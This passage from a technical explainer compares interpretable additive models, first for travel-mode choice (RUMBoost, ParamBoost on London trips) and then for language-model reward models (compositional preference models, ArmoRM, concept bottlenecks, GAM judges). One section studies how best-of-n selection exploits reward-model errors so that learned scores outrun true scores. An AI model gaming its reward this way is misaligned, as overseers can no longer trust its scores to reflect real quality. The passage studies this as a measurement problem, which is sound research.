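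$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

With scores of 0 for walking, 1 for the bus and 1.5 for the car, the probabilities are 12%, 33% and 55%. If there are only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{V_1}$ gives

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{V_1}}{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_1-V_2)}} = \sigma(V_1 - V_2),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who can't walk would choose the car over the bus $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, of the time.

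The earlier reward models use the same curves for both kidney patients or for every document. Here, walking, cycling, public transport and driving are fixed, named options, so each can have its own curves. Facts about the traveller therefore need not cancel when two options are compared. If being 70 adds 0.3 to the utility of driving and subtracts 0.5 from the utility of cycling, it shifts the difference between them by 0.8 in favour of driving.

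### How RUMBoost learns its curves

In the standard linear model, driving time enters the utility of driving as a fixed weight times the number of hours. *RUMBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2024) replaces each such weight with a sum of small decision trees that split on only one variable. Training works much like that of an explainable boosting machine, which takes the variables in turn. But in each round, RUMBoost tries many thresholds on every permitted variable and, for each mode, keeps the single split that reduces the loss most.

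Suppose the model predicts a 40% chance of driving for every trip that would take over an hour by car, but people drove on only 30% of those trips. Apart from a constant factor, the correction for them is $(0.30-0.40)/(0.40\times0.60) \approx -0.42$, and a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks it to about −0.04. Training on London trips took 1,300 rounds.

A mode's utility may depend only on its own attributes and on general facts about the traveller and trip, such as age, departure time and distance. Each tree splits once, so no two variables can interact. The curves for time, cost and distance must fall monotonically, so the program rejects any split that would give the slower or more expensive side the higher value. Because each step falls, their sum does too. Cousins and colleagues also required monotone curves in the kidney study, but the case for them is stronger here because few people want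 a slower or more expensive version of the same journey.

*ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) points out that monotone curves work properly only if each attribute is confined to the utility of its own mode. Suppose the cost of driving could enter every utility, and an extra pound lowered the utility of driving by 0.5 and that of the bus by 0.8. Both curves would fall, yet raising the cost of driving would make driving more likely relative to the bus.

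The fitted curves are staircases, with a slope of zero on each step and an infinite slope at each edge. Some uses of the model need usable slopes, so RUMBoost has a second stage that replaces the staircases with smooth, monotone splines. The program chooses three to eight joining points per curve, using a criterion that rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters.

### The London experiment

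The data describe 81,086 trips from the travel diaries of 17,615 London households over three years. Salvadé and Hillel trained on the first two years and tested on the third. They kept each household's trips together when they split the training data for cross-validation. Otherwise a model could be trained on someone's journey to work and then tested on the same person's journey home. In *A prediction and behavioural analysis of machine learning methods*, Martín-Baos, López-Gómez and colleagues (2023) say this kind of leak partly explains the large lead that an earlier study reported for random forests.

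The table gives the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log P$ for the mode each traveller chose, on the third year. The last column converts the loss into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the chosen mode.

| Model | Test loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear logit | 0.7085 | 49.2% |
| RUMBoost, staircase curves | 0.6737 | 51.0% |
| Deep neural network | 0.6735 | 51.0% |
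| RUMBoost, smoothed | 0.6730 | 51.0% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.6667 | 51.3% |
| LightGBM (unrestricted boosted trees) | 0.6537 | 52.0% |

RUMBoost's curves close just under two-thirds of the gap between straight lines and unrestricted boosting. The whole gap is fairly small compared with the loss of about 1.13 that a model would have if it predicted the overall shares of the four modes for every trip. Some of the remaining gap may come from tuning, because Salvadé and Hillel searched 1,000 settings for LightGBM and each neural network but used mostly default settings for RUMBoost.

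Accuracy also varies little between models. Martín-Baos and colleagues, whose benchmarks Salvadé and Hillel rebuilt, measured how often travelers chose the mode that each model gave the highest probability. On London trips, the linear logit was right 72.5% of the time, the deep network 74.1%, the one-layer network 74.3%, and XGBoost, another unrestricted boosting program, 74.7%. RUMBoost's loss is level with the deep network's, so its accuracy is probably about 74%.

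### What each constraint costs

*ParamBoost* is a later version that builds the curves directly from cubic pieces, without a separate smoothing stage. Salvadé and Hillel used it to add constraints to the London model one at a time:

| Constraints | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Cubic pieces that may jump where they meet | 0.6734 |
| Smooth curves | 0.6749 |
| … and each attribute affects only its own mode | 0.6744 |
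| … and time and cost curves are monotone | 0.6792 |
| … and those curves bend in only one direction | 0.6757 |

All the constraints together raise the loss by 0.0023, about a ninth of the gap by which RUMBoost trailed LightGBM in the earlier experiment. Requiring monotone curves raises it most, by 0.0048, but most of that increase disappears when the bend is fixed too. An extra constraint can't improve the best possible fit to the training data, so the improvement on test trips suggests that the monotone curves had fitted some noise, or that boosting had not found the best monotone curves. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of about 0.001 may mean little.

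The kind of curve hardly matters either. On the same data, a neural additive model had a loss of 0.676 and an explainable boosting machine 0.677, while a linear model had 0.731.

In Salvadé and Hillel's travel-time plots, the constraints mainly changed the curve for cycling. People cycled on only about 3% of trips, so there was little data to stop the unconstrained curve from rising with time. A monotone constraint is useful here because the rise would barely affect the average loss but would badly mislead someone planning a cycle route.

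The constraints on how the curves bend have weaker support. Salvadé and Hillel expected an extra minute to matter less on a long journey than on a short one. The bus and train data did not fit this, so they required those two curves to bend the other way. The final plots are therefore not independent evidence that passengers mind an extra minute more on a long journey.

### Value of time

Economists summarise a travel model by its value of time, the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. It is the slope of the time curve divided by the slope of the cost curve:

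$$\text{value of time} = \frac{f_{\text{time}}'(t)}{f_{\text{cost}}'(c)}.$$

Suppose that for a half-hour drive costing £3, the time curve falls by 0.03 points per minute and the cost curve by 0.12 points per pound. The value of time is then $0.03/0.12 = £0.25$ per minute, or £15 an hour. If both curves are roughly straight around these values, a driver who pays £2.50 more to save ten minutes loses 0.30 points on cost and gains 0.30 on time, so the score stays the same.

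This ratio is a good check on a learned utility because it is in familiar units. Doubling every score or moving a curve up or down would leave it unchanged. Unlike raw scores, it can be compared with wages, fares or the results of another study.

If the cost curve rose by 0.12 points per pound at £3 instead of falling, the value of time would be −£15 an hour, and the model would imply that drivers pay to make their journeys longer. Martín-Baos and colleagues found negative values in practice when they estimated slopes numerically for models with no monotone constraint. XGBoost had the best accuracy on London trips, but its median value of time for car travel was −£10.33 an hour. The median was −£4.02 for the random forest, £41.62 for the linear logit and £50.94 for the deep network. The negative values may partly reflect measurement difficulty, because both tree models produce step-shaped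 curves, whose slopes are hard to estimate.

A monotone constraint guarantees that the value of time is never negative, so a positive value from RUMBoost isn't evidence that the curves are right. The size of the values is more informative. For driving, they cluster around £17.50 an hour, compared with £40 from an earlier linear model. For public transport, their distribution peaks below £1, compared with £8.73 from the linear model. A transport planner would have good reason to question a model in which many passengers wouldn't pay a pound to save an hour. The cost curve may be the cause, since it drops sharply for cheap trips and dividing by a steep cost slope gives a low value of time.

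A flat cost curve causes the opposite problem, because the ratio becomes very large where the slope is near zero. RUMBoost's cost curves level off before falling again at around £2. Salvadé and Hillel leave out the flat regions and cap the plotted values at £100 an hour. The cap makes the plot readable, but the data still contain little information about how people respond to cost where the curves are flat.

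### Interactions and differences between people

In the basic model, everyone whose trip has the same time and cost has the same value of time. One extension lets trees split on both age and travel time, which replaces each mode's two curves with a contour map. On these maps, long walks lower utility more for the young and the old than for people in between. Salvadé and Hillel chose this pair of variables arbitrarily and don't report whether the extension improved predictions.

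Another extension keeps the curves for trip attributes but uses unrestricted boosted trees to compute a personal constant for each mode from all the traveller's characteristics. This lowers the loss from 0.6737 to 0.6626, which closes a little over half of the gap between RUMBoost and LightGBM. The additive model was therefore probably missing mostly the effects of combinations of characteristics, such as age, car ownership and having a licence. But a reader can no longer see how age affects the choice. The only plots of the personal constants are histograms of their values across the population.

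In *Functional effects models*, Salvadé and Hillel (2025) also gave each person their own slopes for time and cost, calculated from their characteristics. The London loss was 0.699 with straight lines and personal constants, compared with 0.673 with shared curves and personal constants. On these trips, the shape of the curves mattered more than differences in people's slopes.

In the same paper, unrestricted boosting had a loss of 0.805 on London trips, but it had no information about the travellers. Comparing it with additive models that did makes them look far better than they are. A RUMBoost model without this information had a loss of 0.824, and a linear model had 0.841. RUMBoost's loss is 0.019 higher than that of unrestricted boosting, almost the same gap as in the original experiment.

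### The 2026 framework

*A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) extends the method beyond the softmax. It divides a choice model into four parts: the curves, the rule for combining them, the rule that turns utilities into probabilities, and the loss. Boosting needs only the derivatives of the last three, so a designer can change any of them and still learn curves. One of the paper's nine models replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal distribution. Another groups similar travel modes so that the unmeasured reasons for choosing them can be correlated.

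Fitting four kinds of curve in each of the nine models gave 36 comparisons with linear versions. The curves had lower test loss in 35 of them. The exception was a model with two classes of traveller and curves that could jump, which was unstable in training. For the ordinary softmax model on Swissmetro, a survey about a proposed high-speed underground railway, the four curve losses were between 0.791 and 0.792, compared with 0.812 for straight lines. Smooth curves also overfitted less. In the softmax model, test loss exceeded training loss by 0.040 for the smoothest curves and by 0.066 for those that could jump.

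The 36 comparisons show that curves predict better than straight lines, but none includes an unrestricted model, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring additivity. The 2025 paper did compare RUMBoost with unrestricted boosting on Swissmetro, again without traveller characteristics, and found a large gap, 0.786 against 0.622. Interactions may not explain that gap, however. Respondents answered about nine questions each, and although Salvadé and Hillel kept London households together when splitting the data, they describe the Swissmetro split only by its percentages. If one person's answers were in both the training and test sets, an unrestricted model could identify people by their combinations of times and prices.

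The 2026 results make a leak more plausible. In the 2025 paper, personal constants cut RUMBoost's Swissmetro loss from 0.786 to 0.630. In 2026, Salvadé and Hillel kept each respondent's answers together, and a model with personal slopes for travel time had a slightly higher loss than one without, at 0.801 against 0.791. A leak would explain why personal terms helped only in the first test, although the later model also used four characteristics instead of eight.

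### What recorded trips can and cannot show

A diary records the trip someone made but not the alternatives. For London, the times of the other modes come from Google's route planner and the costs from a separate model. The analysis assumes that all four modes were available to everyone, so someone who had no bicycle that day looks the same as someone who dislikes cycling.

The recorded choice may not be the traveller's own. The driving category includes passengers, and its age curve is high for children and lowest at about 20. Children presumably travel by car because a parent decided to drive, so the curve describes who travels by car rather than how much people of each age want to.

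The larger difficulty is that nobody assigned times and costs at random. In a Swiss dataset, Martín-Baos and colleagues found that leaving distance out of a linear model's utility for driving made the car's value of time negative. People preferred the car for long trips, which also cost more, so the model attributed this preference to the higher cost. Suppose each pound really lowers the utility of driving by 0.10, each kilometre raises it by 0.05, and a pound buys five kilometres. Without distance in the model, each extra pound appears to raise utility by $5 \times 0.05 - 0.10 = 0.15$.

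A monotone constraint wouldn't correct this error. When the data rise, the best-fitting curve that isn't allowed to rise is flat, so the model would imply that drivers don't care about cost. A flat curve would look much more reasonable than a rising one, and the analyst would lose the clearest sign that a variable was missing. It is therefore worth fitting the curves without constraints first, and looking for the cause of any wrong slope before adding a constraint to prevent it.

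Some missing variables, such as a liking for trains, are harder to add than distance. People who like trains may choose to live near a station, which shortens their rail journeys. The rail-time curve would then be too steep, because it would include their liking for trains as well as the effect of journey time. Testing on a later year can't reveal the mistake, since people who like trains will still live near stations. The curve would be misleading only if someone used it to predict the effect of a faster line.

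Predicting the effect of a change is difficult even without confounding. Martín-Baos and colleagues simulated choices from known utilities, then made one option more attractive, which moved some of its attributes beyond the range of the training data. XGBoost's average error in the options' shares was about half a point or less under the original conditions, but between 3.4 and 5.0 points after the change. RUMBoost's step-shaped curves are also flat beyond their last step, but with RUMBoost, unlike XGBoost, an analyst can see on the plot where the data end and the curve goes flat.

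Surveys avoid some of these problems because the researchers set the times and prices. Swissmetro respondents didn't have to pay the fares, though, and each respondent's answers depended on their earlier ones. Adding a respondent's previous answer to the softmax model lowered its loss from 0.79 to 0.72, which Salvadé and Hillel attribute to inertia within the questionnaire, not to travel habits.

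In a simulation for the 2025 paper, Salvadé and Hillel drew every attribute independently at random. RUMBoost with personal constants recovered those constants with an average error of 0.043 on new people, and its curves matched the true straight lines. In everyday travel, attributes rarely vary independently. A fare rise on some routes but not on similar ones would come closer to the simulated conditions, and an analyst could check whether passenger numbers fell by as much as the cost curve predicted.

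## Language models: adding up scores for named qualities

Travel records come with times and costs, and search datasets come with click counts. A language model's answer is only text. A program can count the words, but something has to turn qualities such as factual accuracy or readability into numbers before an additive reward model can use them. That scorer is usually another language model. Write $q$ for the question, $a$ for the answer and $s_j(q,a)$ for the answer's rating on quality $j$. The reward model is then

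$$r(q,a) = \sum_j f_j\big(s_j(q,a)\big).$$

Anyone can look at the curves $f_j$ and check the addition, but the scorer is a large neural network, so its scores are about as hard to explain as the output of an ordinary reward model.

The scorer also makes the restriction to a sum less limiting. If the designer adds a quality called "suitable length for this question", an additive model can represent a judge who wants short answers to easy questions and long answers to hard ones, because the scorer has already combined length with difficulty. In the extreme case, a model whose only quality was "overall quality" would be additive but would explain nothing. A reader therefore learns more from the sum when the qualities are narrow enough to check.

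### Thirteen ratings and a length

The clearest example of this design is the compositional preference model from *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Flan-T5-XL as scorers. Both scorers are long out of date, so the results below are of historical interest.

The scorer rates each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, using a separate prompt for each. They include helpfulness, factuality, readability, relevance and whether the answer has enough detail. Length is a fourteenth feature. The program rescales each feature to have mean zero and standard deviation one, subtracts one answer's values from the other's, and fits a logistic regression to people's choices. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which each feature contributes linearly to an answer's score.

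One of the published examples asks for some history of the Mona Lisa. Answer A says that the painting hangs in the Louvre and attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci. Answer B says that "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted it in the late 18th century. The table combines the GPT-3.5 ratings for five qualities with the fitted weights:

| Quality | Weight | Rating of A | Rating of B | Contribution to A's lead |
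|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | 0.278 | 0.264 |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.909 | 0.859 | 0.258 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 2.588 | −0.239 | 0.122 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.880 | 0.239 | 0.118 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 1.901 | 1.901 | 0 |

On these five qualities, A leads by 0.76 points, which gives it a 68% chance of being preferred. Oddly, B's factuality rating is above the training average, although B gets both the painter and the century wrong. Another answer, which credited the painting to Bernini, received −0.851. If B had received that rating, A's chance would have been 73%. The sum shows how much the factuality rating affected the result, but not why GPT-3.5 rated one false attribution so much higher than another.

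The names of the qualities can also mislead a reader who has the weights but not the prompts. The prompt for "biased" defines 10 as "not biased at all", so its positive weight means that people prefer less biased answers. "Too long" also has a reversed scale.

Changing the scorer changes the apparent preferences. With GPT-3.5's ratings, readability has a weight of +0.184 and helpfulness has the largest weight, 0.246. With Flan-T5's ratings, fitted to the same dataset of human choices, readability has a weight of −0.120 and helpfulness 0.037. Some of this instability may come from overlap between the qualities, but either way, one can't read the weights as facts about what people value. A large weight on helpfulness wouldn't explain much anyway, since the people who made the choices were judging helpfulness.

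### Comparison with a standard reward model

Go and colleagues took 20,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, which contains comparisons between answers from an AI assistant, and SHP, which contains comparisons between replies that people posted online. They built the standard reward model by giving Flan-T5-XL a single numerical output and training it on people's choices.

They measured how well each reward model picked answers. A smaller version of Flan-T5 wrote 16 answers to each question, and the reward model scored them. Claude 2, standing in for a human judge, then compared the top-scoring answer with a random one from the same 16. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the top-scoring answer. The reference models are unrestricted reward models that other developers had trained on larger datasets.

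| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of GPT-3.5 ratings | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Sum of Flan-T5 ratings | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard model, Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Reference model | 82.9% | 61.9% |

On HH-RLHF, the sum of Flan-T5 ratings beats the standard model by 15 points, although both use the same network. About 12 of those points came from prompting the language model for a rating instead of training it on choices, since Flan-T5's helpfulness rating alone won 70.7% of the time. The other features added 3.5 points, about one standard error. On SHP, the sum's lead over the standard model is also well within the error.

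The standard model probably had too little data. A prompted scorer can use everything it learned in its original training, while the standard model has to learn a new output from at most 20,000 examples. Go and colleagues suggest this explanation, and the reference models support it, since an unrestricted model trained on more data did about as well on HH-RLHF as the sum of GPT-3.5 ratings.

Go and colleagues report these win rates but not how often each model predicted people's choices on new comparisons. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) later measured this for the same 14 features, using GPT-4 as the scorer. The sum of the scores predicted 68.9% of choices on HH-RLHF and 65.9% on SHP. They didn't compare it with an unrestricted model.

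### Selecting harder for a high score

A reward model can predict choices well and still fail when a developer searches for answers that score highly, because the search also finds the model's mistakes. Go and colleagues tested this by choosing the best of $n$ answers and raising $n$ to 256. A standard measure of how far this selection moves the answers from the language model's usual ones is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

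which is 1.8 for the best of 16 and 4.5 for the best of 256.

The researchers treated the reference model's score as the true score, so that they could tell when a reward model's high score was undeserved. The reference model also labelled the comparisons used to train each reward model. The researchers tracked both scores as $n$ grew, and the table gives the rank correlation between their averages. A value of 1 means that the two averages always rose together.

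| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of GPT-3.5 ratings (up to $n = 16$) | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Sum of Flan-T5 ratings | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard model, Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

Go and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 only up to $n = 16$ because of the cost, so its figures come from an easier test. Rating 256 answers to each of 100 questions on 13 qualities takes 332,800 prompts. The fair comparison is between the two Flan-T5 models, where the sum was much more robust to choosing from more answers. On SHP, choosing from more answers with the standard model gave almost no reliable improvement in the true score. The gap between learned and true scores still widened for every model as $n$ grew, so the sum only delayed the problem.

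A likely reason is that a model with only 14 weights can't fit much noise. The researchers trained two copies of each reward model on separate halves of the data. The two copies of the sum gave similar scores even to answers that one of them had selected, and they needed only about 500 training examples to become this consistent. Copies of the standard models disagreed much more.

Both copies use the same scorer, so they can agree and still be wrong. If the scorer gives high factuality ratings to confident falsehoods, both copies will reward them. The test with the reference model can catch some of these errors, but the reference model is also a network and has its own faults.

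The sum lets a developer see which qualities selection favours. As $n$ grew, ratings for detail and for considering context rose much more than ratings for readability. A developer could notice this before anyone complained that the answers had become hard to read. With a standard reward model, the developer would see only the total go up. Selection is only one way to use a reward model, and these experiments did not train a language model on the sum.

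### Errors that enter before the sum

Adding up many ratings can average out the scorer's mistakes, but only if the mistakes are different. Suppose 14 ratings have equal weights of $1/14$, each has an error with standard deviation $s$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error in the total then has standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{14} + \frac{13}{14}\rho}.$$

This is $0.27s$ if the errors are independent and $0.73s$ if their correlation is 0.5. In the second case, adding more qualities would hardly reduce it. Shared errors are likely when one language model produces all the ratings. For example, a confident tone may lead it to overrate factuality, helpfulness and relevance together.

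*From Many Voices to One* addresses this problem by modelling the hidden factors that influence several language-model judges at once, which reduced the error in their combined score by up to 25%. According to *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, judges' scores often differ systematically from people's. The paper models these differences as a weighted sum of measured properties. A method like this could also make some of the scorer's bias readable, but only the part that depends on the measured properties.

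People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) puts the same detailed questions to human judges and to a language model, mostly with answers from 1 to 4. It then trains a neural network to predict a particular judge's ratings from the language model's answers. This accounts for differences between judges, but the answers are no longer combined in a sum that a reader can follow.

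### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the question

A compositional preference model gives each quality the same weight for every question. Fixed weights don't suit a quality like safety, which matters a great deal for a question about explosives but hardly at all for one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presented ArmoRM, which chooses the weights separately for each question.

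ArmoRM starts from an ordinary reward model built on Llama-3 8B. Training freezes that network and fits a linear layer that turns its internal numbers into 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The layer learns from eight datasets of numerical ratings. Converting these ratings to comparisons would lose information, because a pair rated 5 and 1 and a pair rated 3 and 2 would both become "the first is better".

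A second network, called the gating network, takes Llama's internal representation of the question and outputs 19 weights, which are never negative and add up to one. It learns from people's choices through the Bradley–Terry loss. Zhuang and colleagues' ranking model does something similar with a user's region and language, but one can plot the weights for every region in a grid, which isn't possible for every question someone could ask.

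ArmoRM also corrects for length. Most of its ratings rise with verbosity, so it subtracts some of the verbosity rating $v$ from each rating $r_i$:

$$R(q,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} w_i(q)\,\big[r_i(q,a) - \lambda_i\, v(q,a)\big].$$

The researchers chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a large collection of answers rated by AI. The total could still be related to length, because the weights change from one question to the next. The correction also makes the model harder to edit, because deleting the term for verbosity would no longer remove verbosity from the other terms.

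For a single question, the score is still an exact sum. What ArmoRM gives up is the guarantee that a change in one feature has the same effect everywhere. Suppose one answer is 0.4 better than another on helpfulness and 0.6 worse on safety. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it leads by $0.32 - 0.12 = 0.20$. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it trails by $0.42 - 0.12 = 0.30$. In terms of Di Cecco's four-score test, raising rating $i$ by $\delta$ under question $q$ and then under question $q'$ gives a difference of

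$$\big[w_i(q) - w_i(q')\big]\,\delta,$$

leaving the length correction aside. An additive model would always give zero. The question therefore interacts with every quality, and one plot per quality no longer describes the model. A developer can read the 19 weights for any question they think of, but can't rule out strange weights for the others.

On RewardBench, a test of how often reward models score the better of two answers higher, ArmoRM did better overall than the ordinary reward model it started from:

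| Category | ArmoRM | Ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Hard chat | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Earlier preference datasets | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Overall (last category has half weight) | 89.0 | 83.6 |

In 2024, ArmoRM's score of 89.0 was close to the 89.3 of a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The models in that comparison, including GPT-4o as a judge, are now far behind the best available, so the score is useful only for comparing ArmoRM with other models of its time.

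A readable sum may still reduce performance despite the 5.4-point gain, because ArmoRM differs from the ordinary model in other ways. It is more flexible in one respect, since it can apply different weights for each question, while the ordinary model applies one fixed set of weights to the network's internal numbers. ArmoRM also learned from additional ratings and comparisons. A version with 19 fixed weights would separate the effect of the named ratings from the effect of the gating, but the published results don't include one.

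### Concept bottlenecks

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, raise further objections to ArmoRM. Some of its qualities are redundant, its ratings are unevenly spread across datasets, and its underlying network had already trained on the same preference data. Nobody had tested whether the individual ratings were accurate, and a rating called "honesty" could measure honesty inaccurately and still help to predict choices.

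Their alternative is a concept bottleneck, a network that first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its output only from those. They used ten concepts, such as correctness, coherence and safety. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and labelled which was better on each concept. As in ArmoRM, a separate network sets the weights based on the question, so this model isn't additive across questions either.

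Labelling every concept for every pair is expensive, so the program chooses which labels to request. The best method requests the label that should most reduce the model's uncertainty. It improved accuracy on the concepts faster than random choice did, while accuracy on preferences stayed about the same. Judging a readable reward model by its predictions alone can therefore be misleading, because two versions can predict preferences equally well even when one is much worse at measuring the qualities it names.

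The experiment can't show how much accuracy a bottleneck loses, because Laguna and colleagues had no unrestricted model for comparison. They also generated the preference labels from a weighted sum of the ten concept labels, so a weighted sum was bound to fit well. They point out that bottlenecks can leak, meaning that a concept's score carries information unrelated to the concept. If a network learned to raise "readability" slightly for answers with bullet points because people chose those answers, the reward would still be an exact sum of the concept scores, but "readability" would be the wrong name for one of them.

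### Letting a program find the features

Naming the features in advance risks leaving out something that people care about. Bravansky and colleagues had a program propose them. GPT-4o compared each of 1,000 preferred answers with five others and suggested features that set it apart. The program grouped similar features and dropped any that applied to fewer than 5% of the answers. It then repeatedly picked the remaining feature that most helped a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict the wording of the answers. GPT-4 rated answers on the chosen features, and a linear model combined the ratings, as in Go and colleagues' work.

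The table shows accuracy on new comparisons, with win rates against a random answer in brackets:

| Features | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 chosen by experts | 68.9% (81%) | 65.9% (56.2%) |
| 5 found automatically | 63.6% (83%) | 61.9% (65.1%) |
| 14 found automatically | 65.5% (82%) | 65.8% (68.5%) |
| 50 found automatically | 68.1% (80%) | 67.9% (55%) |

On HH-RLHF, the program needed 50 features to come close to what experts achieved with 14. This makes sense because it chose features that help to predict wording, and such a feature, like the topic of an answer, may have nothing to do with whether people like the answer. But the program ignored people's choices when picking features, so it couldn't pick a feature just because it happened to match those choices.

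Adding features improved accuracy but did not lead to better choices of answers. On SHP, going from 14 to 50 features raised accuracy by 2 points but lowered the win rate from 68.5% to 55%, barely above chance. A developer who chose the number of features by accuracy would therefore have had more features to read and a worse model for selecting answers. Bravansky and colleagues found that the SHP model with five features was also the most consistent when they retrained it on different data.

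Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compute the score as a weighted sum of features that have no names. A network learns the features from many people's choices. The researchers then freeze the features and fit only a new set of weights for each new person. A few examples are enough, because fitting the weights is a simple classification problem. A reader can see how much feature 7 matters to someone, but not what it measures.

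### Keeping the text model and adding features

Another approach leaves the unrestricted model in place. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, add four features to a text model: length, toxicity, whether the answer is a refusal, and its similarity to the question. Write $h$ for the network's internal representation of the text and $f$ for the four features. The score is

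$$r = w^\top h + \phi^\top f + \psi^\top (h \odot f),$$

where the last term lets the text and the features interact. This model isn't additive in any useful sense. The weights in $\phi$ are readable, but they cover only part of each feature's effect, and the first term can respond to anything in the text, including its length and toxicity.

Oprea and Bâra tested ten networks on HH-RLHF. The text-only versions predicted between 60% and 72% of choices, and the extra features raised every one of them by 7 to 11 points. The best network gave these results:

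| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 74% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 78% |
| Text and all four features | 83% |

Go and colleagues used the same network as their reference reward model for HH-RLHF. Its 72% is the nearest available comparison for the 68.9% that 14 expert features achieved on that dataset. The difference of about 3 points is only a rough estimate of what is lost by replacing the text with a sum of ratings, because the two studies used different samples and GPT-4, a much larger model, produced the ratings. The sum is 14 points behind the combined model's 83%.

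The gain from the four features is surprising, since the network's input already included the text they describe. Preferred answers were on average only 16 characters longer than rejected ones, yet adding length as a feature raised accuracy by 3 points. The networks had evidently not learned all the useful signals on their own, nor had Zhuang and colleagues' unrestricted ranking network.

Oprea and Bâra needed two methods, SHAP and LIME, to explain this model's scores. Both estimate how much each word affected the result, a step that an additive model doesn't need, and they don't always agree. In one rejected answer about alcohol, LIME gives the word "drink" a small positive weight and SHAP gives it a clearly negative one.

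### Do curves beat straight lines?

All the models so far are linear in their ratings, even where the weights vary by question. Raising an answer's detail rating from 9 to 10 therefore adds as much to its score as raising it from 2 to 3. If people stop caring once an answer has enough detail, selecting answers with high linear scores will still favor more detail.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, fitted curves. Ten language-model judges rated 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback on qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and harmlessness. A GAM with one spline per judge then combined the ratings to predict an overall score. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that each method explained:

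| Method | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Average of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| GAM | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The neural network could combine the ten ratings in any way, but it scored only 0.003 higher than the GAM. With a less noisy target, the GAM was slightly ahead, at 0.695 against 0.690. So once an answer has been turned into ten ratings, adding them up seems to lose almost nothing. But neither model was given the text, so the comparison can't measure how much was lost by reducing the answer to ratings.

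The lead of 0.031 over linear regression is harder to interpret. As the baselines are described, the regression had only one input, either the average of the judges or the best single judge. The GAM could therefore score higher by giving truthfulness more weight than creativity, even if all its curves were straight lines. Comparing it with a linear model that has ten separate weights would show whether the curves helped. The test set also had only 400 answers, so the standard error of each $R^2$ is about 0.03, although errors that the two models share would partly cancel. The GAM did best with few spline pieces and strong smoothing, so the useful curves were probably close to straight.

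The curves also make faults easy to see. Faustino, a member of the team, described an earlier version in which the curves for relevance, reasoning and style rose steadily, while those for harmlessness, privacy and bias were flat or wavy. A model like that would barely penalise a harmful answer. The training data may have contained too few harmful answers. The later paper's importance scores are less helpful. They are one minus a p-value, so they indicate how sure one can be that a judge has some effect, but don't measure its size.

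The overall scores in this study came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. A language model's overall scores may be easier to predict from ratings of named qualities than a person's are. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, compared about 28,000 human reviews of conference papers with as many by GPT-4o. Each review rated soundness, presentation and contribution and gave an overall score. They calculated the smallest squared error possible when predicting the overall score with a function of the three ratings that never falls when a rating rises. It was 1.25 for the human reviews and 0.32 for GPT-4o's. Some of the difference arises because the human reviews came from many people with different priorities. But a reward model will probably look more accurate when tested on a language model's labels than on people's.

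Kitch and Shah also have better evidence that people's preferences are nonlinear, although it comes from hotel ratings. Tripadvisor users rate a stay from one to five stars overall and on six qualities, including cleanliness, service and location. The researchers compared a linear model with one that could take any shape, including interactions between qualities, as long as its output never fell when a rating rose. The flexible model's squared error was 8% to 12% lower. With the other ratings at three stars, raising service from one star to two increased the overall rating a lot, but raising it from four to five barely changed it.

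This result also limits how much curves alone could help, because the flexible model can represent any sum of rising curves. On the 2019 reviews, the linear model's error was 0.245, and no function of the permitted kind could have had an error below 0.204 on the test data. Rising curves could therefore have reduced the error by at most 17%. The flexible model reduced it by 12%, but the data don't show how much of that came from curves and how much from interactions.

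For some judges, curves would not help. Kitch and Shah prove that for certain rising preference functions, every GAM, even one with interaction terms, has an error comparable to guessing. A milder case is a judge who scores an answer by its worst quality. Suppose an answer is worth 1 point if it is both accurate and readable, and 0 otherwise. The four-score test gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, so the two qualities interact. People may well judge text this way, since a clear explanation of something false is no use to them.

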